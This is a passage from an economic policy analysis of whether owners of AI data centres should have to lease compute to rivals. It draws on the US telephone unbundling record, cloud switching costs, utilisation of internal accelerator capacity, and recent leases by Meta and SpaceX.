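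The British authority provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft were consistently earning more on their capital than it cost them. ICLE responded in 2025 that companies have to earn such returns on their successes to justify risky building, and that cloud profits shouldn't be treated like a water company's because innovation drives the market. It added that high returns attract entrants who compete them away. But if profits stay high for years, either the risks were large or too few competitors are entering, and the returns alone don't show which.

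The duty does less harm in this example if rivals can claim only part of the capacity. With a tenth of it open to them at the $12 billion price, the good outcome brings in $15.6 billion and the company still gains $800 million on average. It breaks even when they can claim half. But even a small duty stops projects that were barely worth building. If the good outcome were $14.2 billion, the company would gain $100 million on average without the duty and lose $10 million with the one-tenth duty.

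Rivals could also share the risk. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2004 about telephone networks that compulsory leasing gives entrants a free option, because they can rent if demand is strong and stay away if it isn't. If rivals instead had to book half the data centre before construction and pay $5.25 billion whatever the demand, the owner would gain $750 million on average, a little less than without any duty to lease. Its loss in the bad outcome would be $1.75 billion instead of $4 billion. Large AI developers already sign such contracts, but new start-ups usually can't.

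This objection therefore applies more to some proposals than to others. Ramzanali's draft bill requires a cloud company to treat similar customers alike but doesn't cap what it charges them, so the owner could still collect its $16 billion. Narechania and Sitaraman want a rule on prices, and how much it would discourage building depends on how it treats risk. Goldstein and Salib think price and quality regulation would be especially harmful in AI, because even leading experts disagree about the way forward and the only way to find out is to let many companies make large bets. They draw on the idea, from the 2025 Nobel laureates in economics Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, that innovation peaks where companies face competition but can still profit from what they invent.

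Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, found a related trade-off in an economic model of companies that pay to adapt an AI model to specialised work. Policies that lower these companies' prices also weaken their incentive to pay for quality, and consumers gain only when the costs of compute or data preparation are high. However, the study models the customers of AI providers and doesn't cover decisions to build data centres.

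Economists and policymakers may disagree about whether less building would be a loss. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and it treats over-investment as a danger to the whole economy. On that view, cancelling some data centres would be welcome. But advocates of access can't easily make this argument, because the start-up's problem is a shortage of chips.

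### The American telephone experiment

The United States once tried compulsory sharing on a large scale. In the early 1990s most American households could buy local telephone service from only one company, which owned the wires. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required these incumbents to lease parts of their networks to competitors on "just, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory" terms. An entrant could lease just the copper line to a customer's home and connect it to its own equipment, or lease everything, including the switches that route calls, and sell service without owning a network. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider whether entrants would be impaired without a given part when deciding whether incumbents must lease it.

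The Act called for prices based on cost and allowed a reasonable profit. In 1996 the Commission chose a method called TELRIC, for "total element long-run incremental cost". Regulators in each state estimated what a line or a switch would cost in a network built with the most efficient technology available, keeping only the locations of the incumbent's switching offices. They based rents on that estimate rather than on what the incumbent had spent. If a line had cost $1,000 to install and an efficient new one would cost $700, the rent had to cover $700. Incumbents protested that no real company could match this imaginary network, and that the price left out the risk of building equipment that might soon be out of date.

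The incumbents said that they would have little reason to improve a network their competitors could lease cheaply, and that the competitors would have little reason to build their own. Supporters of compulsory access expected competition to force the incumbents to modernise. They also expected entrants to climb a "ladder of investment", renting at first and building their own networks once they had enough customers.

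The duty's apparent early success did not last. The Supreme Court upheld the pricing method in 2002, noting the entrants' figure of $55 billion invested in new facilities by the end of 2000. By the time of the ruling, the telecoms boom had collapsed and many of those entrants had failed. Companies that leased whole lines with switching did better for a while and had about 17 million lines by 2004. Their business depended on the duty, and it withered after the Commission, following repeated court losses over what incumbents had to lease, stopped requiring incumbents to lease switching for ordinary customers.

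Economists who compared states reached conclusions that appear to conflict. Robert Willig and three colleagues found in 2002 that incumbents invested 2% to 3% more where lease prices were 1% lower. AT&T, which was then leasing lines from the incumbents, submitted their study to the Commission. Robert Crandall, Allan Ingraham and Hal Singer reported in 2004 that entrants' own lines grew faster, relative to leased ones, in states where leasing was more expensive. Both findings could be true, since cheaper leasing may have led incumbents to invest more and entrants to rent lines instead of building them.

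Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan studied broadband instead. From 1999 entrants could lease just the part of a telephone line that carries broadband, and in 2003 the Commission decided to phase out that right. Hazlett and Caliskan found in 2008 that subscriptions to broadband over telephone lines grew faster after the decision, even relative to cable broadband, which had never been subject to the duty. But more subscriptions don't necessarily mean more investment, and incumbents were also cutting prices at the time to catch up with cable. In 2009 Carlo Cambini and Yanyan Jiang reviewed the research and concluded that most studies pointed to less investment by both incumbents and entrants under compulsory access, but that economists had not reached a consensus.

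Researchers disagree about how the duty to lease telephone lines affected investment, partly because so much else happened at once. The duty arrived with the internet boom, the crash followed within five years, and customers were leaving for cable and mobile phones throughout, so national figures can't isolate the effect of leasing. Comparing states avoids that problem, but regulators set lower rents in dense cities, where lines are cheaper to provide and companies would invest more anyway. Researchers have to correct for this, and their results depend on how they do it. Companies with money at stake also paid for some of the research.

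Much of the copper network was decades old, and incumbents had built it under regulation that let them recover their costs from customers who had no other supplier. Accelerators are new and have to be replaced within years, and private companies bear the risk of investing in them. Fibre is the closer precedent. In 2003 the Commission exempted most new fibre lines to homes from compulsory leasing because it feared that the requirement would stop companies from laying them. Verizon, one of the largest incumbents, began building a large fibre network the following year. Opponents of sharing often cite Verizon's investment, although competition from cable companies gave Verizon a strong reason to build anyway.

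The telephone record doesn't show that compulsory access stops investment. It gives more reason to worry that entrants will rent cheaply and never build, which in computing would mean fewer companies like CoreWeave. Enforcing the access rules was also a burden. The dispute that led to the Supreme Court's Trinko judgment in 2004 began with complaints that Verizon was filling its rivals' orders late.

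## The case for regulating contracts and switching instead

Under the American telephone rules, officials decided who could lease a line and at what price. A third group of authors would let the owners of compute make those choices, and would regulate the terms that keep customers from switching providers. This is the least demanding of the possible duties, with some added limits on exclusive contracts.

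Two papers from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, set out this position in the most detail. Meyers and Bourreau assess the market in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), then make recommendations in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported both papers, though CERRE says none of them is responsible for the contents. Carugati made an early statement of the position in *The competitive relationship between cloud computing and generative AI* (2023), published by Bruegel, another Brussels think tank, and worried most about exclusive partnerships and technical obstacles to switching.

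The economic argument concerns switching costs. A customer moves only if it expects to gain more than the move costs, so its current provider can overcharge it by up to roughly that amount. Providers may compete hard to sign customers, which Meyers and Bourreau say reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They expect the most harm if providers can charge existing customers more than new ones, or if the market stops growing and providers try to extract more money from the customers they already have. Cloud revenue is still growing fast, so the market seems unlikely to stop growing soon.

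### Charges for moving data out

Cloud companies generally let customers bring data in for free and charge by the gigabyte to take it out. Customers pay these "egress fees" when they leave for good and whenever they send data between two clouds they use at once. The French competition authority objects that customers can't predict how much data they will want to move in several years' time, so they tend to ignore the fees when they compare providers. It also objects that high egress fees let a large cloud company advertise low prices for storage and computing that a small one can't match.

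Meyers and Bourreau recommend applying the EU Data Act's ban on switching charges, which takes effect in January 2027. The research they review gives the ban only partial support. Joshua Gans and two colleagues found in 2023 that abolishing egress fees could push up other charges, which would hurt customers who move little data, but they assumed a competitive market. Gary Biglaiser and three colleagues modelled a dominant cloud with a small rival. In their model, a ban left customers better off only if switching costs were not too high, and the dominant company lost more than customers gained. More customers switched, but some went from the small company to the dominant one. Manganelli and Schnurr would rather regulate the fees than abolish them, because small companies find it harder to recover the cost of data traffic elsewhere.

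### Credits and committed spending

Cloud credits are allowances of free service. The French authority is worried about the large programmes for start-ups that only the biggest companies run, not the short trials that most cloud companies offer. A start-up with a year of free computing will build its product on the provider's tools, and some programmes give it more credit for doing so. When the credits run out, it must either pay the normal price or pay to move. The authority doubts that a smaller but equally efficient cloud company could match these offers and stay profitable.

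Meyers and Bourreau would monitor credits but not restrict them, because credits lower start-ups' costs and usually indicate that providers are competing. Oracle, which is much smaller than the hyperscalers, also offers AI developers large credits. France has gone further, limiting credits to one year and banning exclusivity clauses attached to them.

Larger customers can get a discount by promising to spend a certain sum over several years. If they spend less, they typically have to pay the difference. According to *The impact of CSAs on competition, a qualitative analysis*, from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, some customers used services they didn't need, or moved more work to the cloud than they otherwise would have, to reach their spending targets. The longest contracts ran for six to eight years at Amazon and eight to ten at Microsoft.

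The effect of such a discount on rivals depends on where the provider sets the target. Suppose a customer needs computing with a list price of $10 million a year and could easily move $3 million of it to another cloud. Its provider offers 20% off everything if the customer buys at least $9 million at list price, which cuts the full bill to $8 million. If the customer moves the $3 million of work, it loses the discount and pays $7 million for the rest. To save the customer money, a rival would have to charge less than $1 million for that work, a third of the list price. If the target were $7 million, the customer would keep its discount on the rest, and the rival would only have to charge less than $2.4 million.

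Opponents of regulation reply that credits and discounts are price competition, and they are largely right. In the CMA's *Parameters of competition*, several cloud providers say price is a key way they compete, including through discounts. The CMA concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that neither credits nor committed-spend agreements were harming competition in their current form, and that rivals could profitably compete against the agreements. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group whose members include Google, had argued that the agreements shut rivals out and should be regulated.

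Meyers and Bourreau accept most of the opponents' argument. They would scrutinize only discounts with very high spending targets, particularly where a customer must repay the discount unless it renews. Unlike Ramzanali's proposed ban on volume discounts, a rule aimed at those cases would leave ordinary price cuts alone.

A ban on spending commitments could also discourage investment, and some data centres might not be built. Hyperscalers say commitments help them plan how much to build, and customers who commit in advance bear part of the risk that demand will be weak.

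### Software written for one provider

Developers usually write AI software with general tools such as PyTorch, which work on several kinds of chip. But they also tune parts of the code to a particular chip to get the most out of expensive hardware. Code tuned to Amazon's Trainium may need substantial rewriting before it runs well on an Nvidia GPU. Hyperscalers also supply their own software for training and managing models, and engineers who know one company's tools need time to learn another's.

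Some developers can't move their model to another cloud. If they adapt an existing model with a hyperscaler's own service, they may be able to use the result only on that company's platform. This particularly hurts small clouds, because many of them have the chips to run a finished model but not to train a large one.

Meyers and Bourreau point out that OpenAI needed at least 17 months to migrate to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and wanted the move to succeed, so the time probably reflects the work involved more than any obstruction.

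Even so, they don't think the case for broad technical rules is clear yet. Many of the obstacles are side effects of new features, and a common standard could make those features harder to introduce. For now they would focus on requiring cloud companies to explain how customers can export their data and in what formats, so that others can build tools to move it. Carugati would go further and have the European Commission clarify the Data Act's vague requirements for clouds to work together. He would let the industry write any standards, which would cover only basic functions.

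Bauer, Dugo and Pandya (2025), in *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice*, also want industry-led standards, and would have governments buy only services that work with several clouds. The Open Cloud Coalition commissioned their study. None of these proposals would much help a developer whose code is tuned to one company's chips.

Meyers and Bourreau also argue that AI developers are sophisticated buyers who think about switching before they choose a cloud. Their earlier paper lists 13 developers, eight of which used more than one of five large providers. By contrast, in the CMA's *Prevalence of multi-cloud*, only 7.5% of ordinary customers used several clouds in 2023, and fewer than 1% change provider each year. Even a developer that uses two clouds can't necessarily move a given job between them, especially if they have different kinds of chip.

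### Exclusive contracts

An exclusive deal may require a developer to rent from only one cloud company, or to let only that company sell its models. It may also bar the cloud company from serving the developer's rivals. Carugati, who wrote when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, feared that such deals would trap both the developer and its customers. He considered extending EU merger control to partnerships that give a cloud company influence but not control over a developer, as German law does. But he thought the change might force officials to review many harmless deals to catch a few bad ones. He preferred to use existing competition law with interim measures, which are orders that apply during an investigation.

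Two years later Meyers and Bourreau were less worried, because most partnerships were not exclusive. They recommended that authorities examine each deal individually, especially any exclusivity clauses. A large spending commitment can have the same effect if it leaves the developer unable to afford another provider. Anthropic had agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, but it had a similar deal with Google, so neither company had all of Anthropic's business.

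A rule against exclusivity wouldn't stop a developer from renting a whole data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. The middle position would allow such deals because it lets owners choose whom to supply.

### What one developer would pay to leave

Suppose a developer stores 500 terabytes of data with Amazon, rents Trainium chips equivalent to 200 H100s, and has tuned its code to the Trainium chips. Renting the chips costs about $3.5 million a year at the average rate implied by OpenAI's spending. The developer wants to move to a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs.

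Amazon's standard US price for taking data out is $0.09 a gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes in a month, $0.085 for the next 40 and $0.07 for the next 100, according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs. Above 150 terabytes the price is $0.05, according to DigitalOcean's *Understanding AWS's Egress Costs*. At these rates, moving 500 terabytes in a month costs $900, $3,400, $7,000 and $17,500 across the four bands, or about $29,000 in all. The other costs in the table are based on the assumptions that four engineers, at $300,000 a year each, spend six months adapting and testing the code, and that the developer pays for both sets of chips for two months.

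| Cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Taking out 500 terabytes | $29,000 |
| Adapting the code | $600,000 |
| Two months of double rent | $580,000 |
| Total | About $1.2 million |

Over a three-year contract worth $10.5 million, the new provider would have to be about 11.5% cheaper to make the move worthwhile. Free data transfer would lower that figure only to about 11.3%. The developer might not have to pay the transfer fee, since AWS offers free transfer to eligible customers who take all their data off its cloud or off one of its services, according to *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*.

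Cheaper engineering would make a bigger difference. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat. If they halved the cost of adapting the code, the new provider would need to be only about 9% cheaper.

Egress fees matter more to a developer that wants to stay with Amazon and also use chips elsewhere. If it copied the 500 terabytes to another cloud every month, it would pay about $346,000 a year at standard prices, or a tenth of its chip rental. Amazon offers free transfer only to departing customers, although customers in the EU can ask for reduced rates. In a shortage, a developer may well want to use spare chips wherever it can find them, and fees on repeated transfers make that expensive.

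### When other clouds are full

Advocates of a duty to serve reply that the freedom to switch helps a developer little if no other provider can serve it. Meyers and Bourreau argue that an owner does little harm by favouring its own products as long as customers have effective alternatives. In 2025, when they wrote this, they expected smaller providers to put growing pressure on the hyperscalers. Google's warning about capacity for 2027 makes it less safe to assume that a developer will find an alternative when it needs one.

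Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell their own AI models, so a developer that moves from one to another still depends on a rival. It can avoid this by renting from a company such as Oracle, which Meyers and Bourreau say some developers prefer because it doesn't compete with them. Even a competitor has less reason to mistreat a customer that can easily leave, but lower switching costs won't help the customer leave unless another provider has chips to rent.

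Carugati noted in 2023 that a temporary shortage could have lasting effects. Developers who go to a hyperscaler because only it has enough chips may stay there after the shortage ends. Rules that make it cheaper to leave would help them then, and would give new cloud companies a better chance of winning their business.

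## Whether capacity kept for internal use is wasted

When cloud providers have no capacity left to rent, the only remaining accelerators are those that owners keep for their own work. If many of these are idle, rivals could use them with little loss to the owners, and a law requiring owners to rent them out would be less drastic than it sounds.

The leading advocates of access don't ask for internal capacity, so they haven't needed to argue that owners waste it, and the argument has to be reconstructed. It would be that when a rival can't rent an idle chip, it buys another one, and society pays for two chips where one would have been enough. European competition authorities have heard similar complaints about companies that hoarded space in gas pipelines. Even if only a small share of spending on computing were needless duplication, it would be expensive. Melissa Otto of the research firm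 Visible Alpha expected spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

Owners have argued, mostly in remarks to investors, that they need a reserve for busy periods and new products, can fill it with less urgent work, and can sell whatever remains. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Meta could use any excess capacity to improve its core business or would find a way to sell it, according to *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors*. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in July 2026 that extra capacity had been "extremely valuable" in the past for expanding products such as Reels, its short-video service, according to a transcript from Meta (2026).

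### Averages and peaks

Suppose an owner has 1,000 servers. Its own work needs 600 on average and 950 at the busiest time, so on average 400 are idle. If it guarantees a rival 200 servers around the clock, it has 800 left, 150 too few at the peak. It must then turn away some of its own users or buy 150 more servers, or 200 more if it wants to keep its margin of 50 for breakdowns. The rival could have bought 200 servers itself, so the guarantee saves very little.

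Interruptible access avoids this. The rival uses the 200 servers whenever the owner needs no more than 800, and returns up to 150 of them as the owner's load rises to 950. If the load is above 800 for only two hours a day, the rival has all 200 servers for the other 22 hours. The owner gives up almost nothing, but the rival can't fully rely on the capacity.

A timetable could also work. An owner whose peak always comes in the evening could guarantee the 200 servers from midnight until noon. But some peaks are hard to predict, such as those that follow a popular new product or the failure of another data centre.

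### Filling the gaps with less urgent work

The best public evidence on how owners use the capacity they keep for themselves comes from Google, though it is old and mainly concerns ordinary servers. Luiz Barroso and Urs Hölzle reported in 2007 that more than 5,000 Google servers ran at between 10% and 50% of their maximum load for most of a six-month period. Charles Reiss and colleagues later studied 29 days of 2011 records from a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. Jobs had reserved roughly all of the cluster's processor capacity, but hourly use stayed below about 60%.

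Google's scheduling software, Borg, narrows this gap by lending out capacity that jobs have reserved but aren't using. If a search service reserves ten processor cores and uses four, Borg estimates how many the service will need, adds a safety margin and gives the rest to work that can wait, such as processing old records. When searches surge, Borg slows or stops the less urgent work and gives the cores back. Abhishek Verma and colleagues reported in 2015 that about a fifth of the work in a typical Google cluster ran on borrowed capacity. They calculated that Google would need 20% to 30% more machines in a typical cluster if it ran urgent and less urgent work on separate machines.

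A company with software like this has already put much of its reserve to use. However, a busy server may be doing work of little value. If an hour of processing old records is worth 20 cents to the owner and a rival would pay a dollar for the same hour, both would gain if the owner rented out the server on interruptible terms. An owner might still refuse because it doesn't want to help a competitor. That would waste capacity, but measuring how busy the servers are wouldn't reveal it.

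### What companies would save by pooling

The complaint about duplicate data centres has a statistical basis. Companies that share capacity need a smaller reserve overall because their demand rarely peaks at the same time. Suppose four firms each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (a measure of how far demand typically strays from its average). If each firm keeps its own reserve of two standard deviations, it needs 140 servers, and the four need 560 in total.

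If their loads are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 40, because high demand at one firm often coincides with low demand at another. Together they need 400 servers plus a reserve of 80, or 480. More generally, if $n$ firms have an average load $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and keep $k$ standard deviations in reserve, the pool needs

$$n\mu + k\sigma\sqrt{n\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

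servers, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two firms' loads. It is 0 if the loads are independent and 1 if they rise and fall together.

| Four firms, each averaging 100 | Apart | Pooled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 20, independent loads | 560 | 480 | 14% |
| Standard deviation 20, correlation 0.5 | 560 | 526 | 6% |
| Standard deviation 20, loads that move together | 560 | 560 | None |
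| Standard deviation 5, independent loads | 440 | 420 | 5% |

The last row resembles model training. A training run keeps its chips busy day and night, so four laboratories that are all training models would save little by sharing. Demand from chatbot users is more uneven, but users in the same countries tend to be awake at the same time, so the loads of competing chatbots probably rise and fall together to some extent.

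A laboratory can also do some pooling on its own by running research jobs at night on chips that its chatbot doesn't need, and pausing the jobs in the morning. OpenAI, for example, has plenty of both research and chatbot work.

Most of the gain from pooling goes to small companies. Suppose the four loads in the first row belong to departments of one owner, which needs 480 servers in total. A start-up that needs 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 2, would have to buy 14 on its own. If it joins the owner's pool, the total rises only from 480 to about 490. The start-up avoids nearly all the cost of its own reserve, but the saving is less than 1% of all the servers involved. The start-up would get the same benefit from any large cloud that rents by the hour, so pooling is a better argument for having a rental market than for opening a particular owner's laboratory.

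### How busy accelerators are

Figures for accelerator use may measure different things. Suppose a company has assigned 90 of its 100 GPUs to users. Programs run on those 90 for 70% of the time, and while they run they achieve 40% of the chip's theoretical speed. The company could truthfully report that 90%, 63% or 25% of its capacity is in use, but only the ten unassigned GPUs are free for a new customer.

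Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model illustrates the difference between idle chips and chips running below full speed. During 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, the run made progress more than 90% of the time despite 419 unexpected interruptions. The chips reached only around 40% of their theoretical speed, largely because they spent time moving data and waiting for one another, so nobody else could have used the other 60%.

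Low use and long queues can therefore occur together. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) followed a GPU cluster for ten days and found that the cluster used 29% of its computing capacity and 16% of its GPU memory. Yet half of the jobs that asked for more than one GPU waited at least two days, and the median wait for a single GPU was nearly two hours. An outsider who saw only the 29% would conclude that the cluster had plenty of capacity to spare, even though its own users were waiting for GPUs.

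Some GPUs sit idle because of where they are. If 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each all have one free, 1,000 GPUs are idle, but there is no room for a job that needs eight in one machine. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports this kind of problem in working clusters at the Chinese company Alibaba. The clusters had plenty of idle GPUs in total, but many were on different machines, lacked enough ordinary processors to work with, or were too far apart on the network. Users had reserved others and weren't using them. Better scheduling could recover some of this capacity for the owner or a rival, and an owner could release unused reservations immediately.

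Universities often waste more. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) expects average use below 30% where each researcher has a dedicated machine, because researchers use their GPUs heavily during experiments and very little between them. This figure wasn't measured, and it is weak evidence about hyperscalers, which have thousands of users and strong reasons to move chips between them. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which studies GPUs that do little while a job occupies them, says that use in its academic cluster doesn't represent industrial fleets, but that some bottlenecks may be worse in fleets that specialise in training or in serving users.

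The large owners don't regularly publish comparable figures for their internal accelerators, so outsiders can't tell how much of that capacity is idle. If even 5% of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google held at the end of 2025 were free at any moment, that would be 250,000, or 25 times the 10,000 that the start-up in the earlier example wanted. But the start-up needs its chips close together for months, so it couldn't use chips that are free only for an hour here and there.

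### Spot markets

Cloud companies already sell interruptible capacity, usually under the name "spot". Amazon introduced it in 2009, and Google and Microsoft have similar services. Discounts can reach about 90%. Amazon normally gives customers two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back, and the other two typically give 30 seconds.

An owner with a truly idle chip has a good reason to rent it out cheaply. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour if electricity is 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. At a spot price of 50 cents an hour, the owner makes 39 cents an hour more by renting out the chip than by leaving it idle.

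But some customers who would have paid full price may buy the cheap hours instead. Suppose the full price is $2 and the owner sells 100 idle chips at 50 cents. The owner gains 39 cents on each new customer and loses $1.50 on each one who switches from the full price. If more than 20 of the 100 buyers are switchers, the owner would do better to leave the chips idle. The waste argument has some force in this case, since somebody would pay to use those chips. The risk of interruption helps to prevent switching, because customers who need reliable service keep paying full price for it.

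Even an active spot market may not reveal how much capacity is spare. Amazon's spot market at first took bids from customers, and the price appeared to follow supply and demand. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues examined the price records and concluded in 2011 that an algorithm had probably set most of the prices at random within a narrow range, using a hidden minimum price. Amazon dropped the bidding system in 2017 and now adjusts prices more gradually. An outsider who sees a high spot price can't tell whether capacity is scarce or Amazon is unwilling to rent it out for less.

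Spot capacity suits work that a customer can split into small pieces, such as processing a large collection of documents. Training a big model on spot capacity is harder because all the chips work on one calculation, and losing a single server usually stops the run. The developer saves progress at intervals and restarts from the last saved point.

Suppose the start-up's 10,000 accelerators sit in 1,250 servers, and the owner takes back each server once every 50 days on average. The training run then stops about 25 times a day. If each stop wastes 20 minutes on lost work and restarting, the start-up loses more than eight hours a day. If the owner instead took back all the servers together for four hours once a week, the start-up would lose less than 3% of its time. Interruptible access could therefore be useful even for training, but only if the owner agreed to take chips back rarely and in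 large blocks, which ordinary spot contracts don't promise.

### Older chips

A laboratory that buys new accelerators for its largest training runs usually keeps the old ones, which it can use to answer users' questions, train smaller models or run experiments. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the same year that when a customer's contract for a batch of H100s ended, his company rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

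Both men have an interest in showing that chips last, because a longer life makes the investment look safer. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that accelerators lose their economic value after two or three years and that the large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming longer lives. That year Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

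If Burry is right, more old chips will become available to rivals, but they will be worth less. A data centre also has a limited supply of electricity. If a new chip does three times as much work for the same power, an owner short of power may do better to retire a working chip than to keep it or rent it out.

### The story about Amazon's spare servers

Amazon Web Services did not begin as a way to sell spare capacity, although people often tell the history of cloud computing as a success for such sales. In their version, Amazon's online shop needed a huge number of servers for Christmas and rented them out for the rest of the year. That would have been a good example of an owner opening internal capacity without a legal order.

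Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, called the story a myth in 2011. He said the new business would have used up the shop's excess capacity within two months of launching. In 2009, Benjamin Black, a former Amazon engineer, traced the business instead to a paper he and his manager, Chris Pinkham, had written in 2003 on how to standardise and automate Amazon's own computing. Near the end, they suggested that Amazon could sell virtual servers to others. Amazon launched its server-rental service in 2006.

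Vogels and Black were both insiders, and a company may prefer to say it had a plan rather than a lucky surplus. But the popular story that Amazon rented out spare servers also has a practical flaw, because Amazon would have needed them back every December, and customers running their own businesses on them wouldn't have accepted that. By late 2010 Amazon's shop had moved its own web servers onto the cloud service. Amazon's example supports the idea that a company can profit from selling outsiders the methods it developed for itself, and then build capacity specifically for them.

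### Meta's plan to sell compute

Meta is a better test of whether owners will sell internal capacity, because it had a great many accelerators but no cloud business. On 1 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building one to sell its excess compute (Stanciuc, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*, 2026). The plans were still in development and could change, according to *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026). Meta's shares rose more than 10%, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, fell 10.8% and 12.4%, because Meta was an important customer and might now become a competitor.

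Zuckerberg confirmed about a week later that Meta was exploring the idea, which he said "makes sense", according to Dina's *Zuckerberg* (2026). By the middle of the month, Meta was in early talks to rent capacity to Anthropic, which had already leased a data centre from SpaceX. Constantin's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (2026) valued the possible deal at $10 billion, while The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) reported more than $10 billion over two years, paid monthly.

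At the average cost implied by OpenAI's spending in 2025, $5 billion a year would rent roughly 250,000 to 330,000 H100-equivalents. That is about an eighth to a sixth of what Meta owned at the end of 2025, though the same money would rent less in a shortage, when rents are higher. An owner that can consider renting out this much has some choice about how to use its internal capacity.

The chips were not necessarily idle. On the July call, Zuckerberg said that Meta was getting many offers for its compute at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". When an analyst asked why Meta was also buying capacity from other companies, he replied that there was nowhere near enough compute to meet demand inside or outside Meta. He expected Meta to earn a much higher margin by selling AI services than by selling the compute they run on, and thought it would be "foolish to basically just sell all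 of the compute" for a short-term profit. Li likewise described direct sales as one of several options that would help pay for Meta's data centres while preserving its access to compute when it needed it.

Meta's "excess" compute is therefore closer to capacity with several possible uses than to unused chips. Rivals' offers show that they value it highly, but Meta may value it more, and only Meta knows what its next-best use would earn. If Meta's forecast of those earnings is too high, it will use chips for its own products when they would have been worth more to Anthropic. A regulator could find that mistake only by forecasting better than Meta, which is much harder than looking for idle machines.

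Meta was still treating compute sales as a possibility at the end of July, and later news doesn't suggest they had become a large business by the autumn. Gerut's account of the October results doesn't mention any income from them. Gerut reported that Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that in the third quarter it spent $2.1 billion more cash than it took in. A lease worth $5 billion a year would cover less than 4% of that capital spending. Five days after the results, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock to pay for more data centres, as Deutscher reported in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (2026).

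## Whether owners refuse rivals when they are free to choose

Meta was free to rent accelerators to Anthropic or keep them, and other large owners have had the same choice. Their decisions test the foreclosure argument, which predicts that an owner will refuse a rival, or offer it bad terms, when the customers the rival would lose are worth more to the owner than the rent. Several owners have signed very large deals with competitors. But Microsoft kept exclusive rights over OpenAI for years, and some owners put their own products first when chips are scarce.

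### SpaceX's leases to competitors

SpaceX trains the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, but in May 2026 it rented Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic would get about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. That comes to about $45 billion in total.

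SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic, a competitor, when a shortage would have hurt Anthropic most. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and saw 80-fold growth in the first quarter. Customers were complaining about usage limits. The investment newsletter markmancapitalinsight, in *Anthropic Just Signed A Compute Deal With Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's other new capacity was six to twelve months away.

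Two more leases followed in June. Google agreed to lease about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in all. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* quotes a Google spokesperson calling this "bridge capacity" for a business product. Reflection AI, a start-up founded to build models anyone can download, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) puts the total at $6.3 billion. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reported that SpaceX also discussed a lease with Microsoft over the summer.

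Anthropic has since ordered much more. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the last of the capacity in December, and Google's payments are roughly $800 million a month, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). At those rates, the three leases would bring in about $12 billion a quarter. SpaceX's entire AI segment, including Grok and the social network X, earned $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

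On the original terms, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.30 an hour for each GPU and Google pays about $11.50. The gap may reflect different chips rather than a markup for the larger competitor. Anthropic's include some older H100s, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If Google's are newer and about twice as fast, the two companies pay about the same for a given amount of computing.

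### How firm the leases are

The leases' full terms overstate what either side has promised. After the first three months, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their lease on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is sure of only about $3.7 billion worth of computing. Either Google or SpaceX can give 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to Virginia Business, so their firm commitment is about six months, or $5.5 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX signed $14.1 billion of new cloud agreements in the second quarter, less than a fifth of what the three leases would bring in if they all ran to the end. The $14.1 billion presumably leaves out most of the rent that customers could still cancel.

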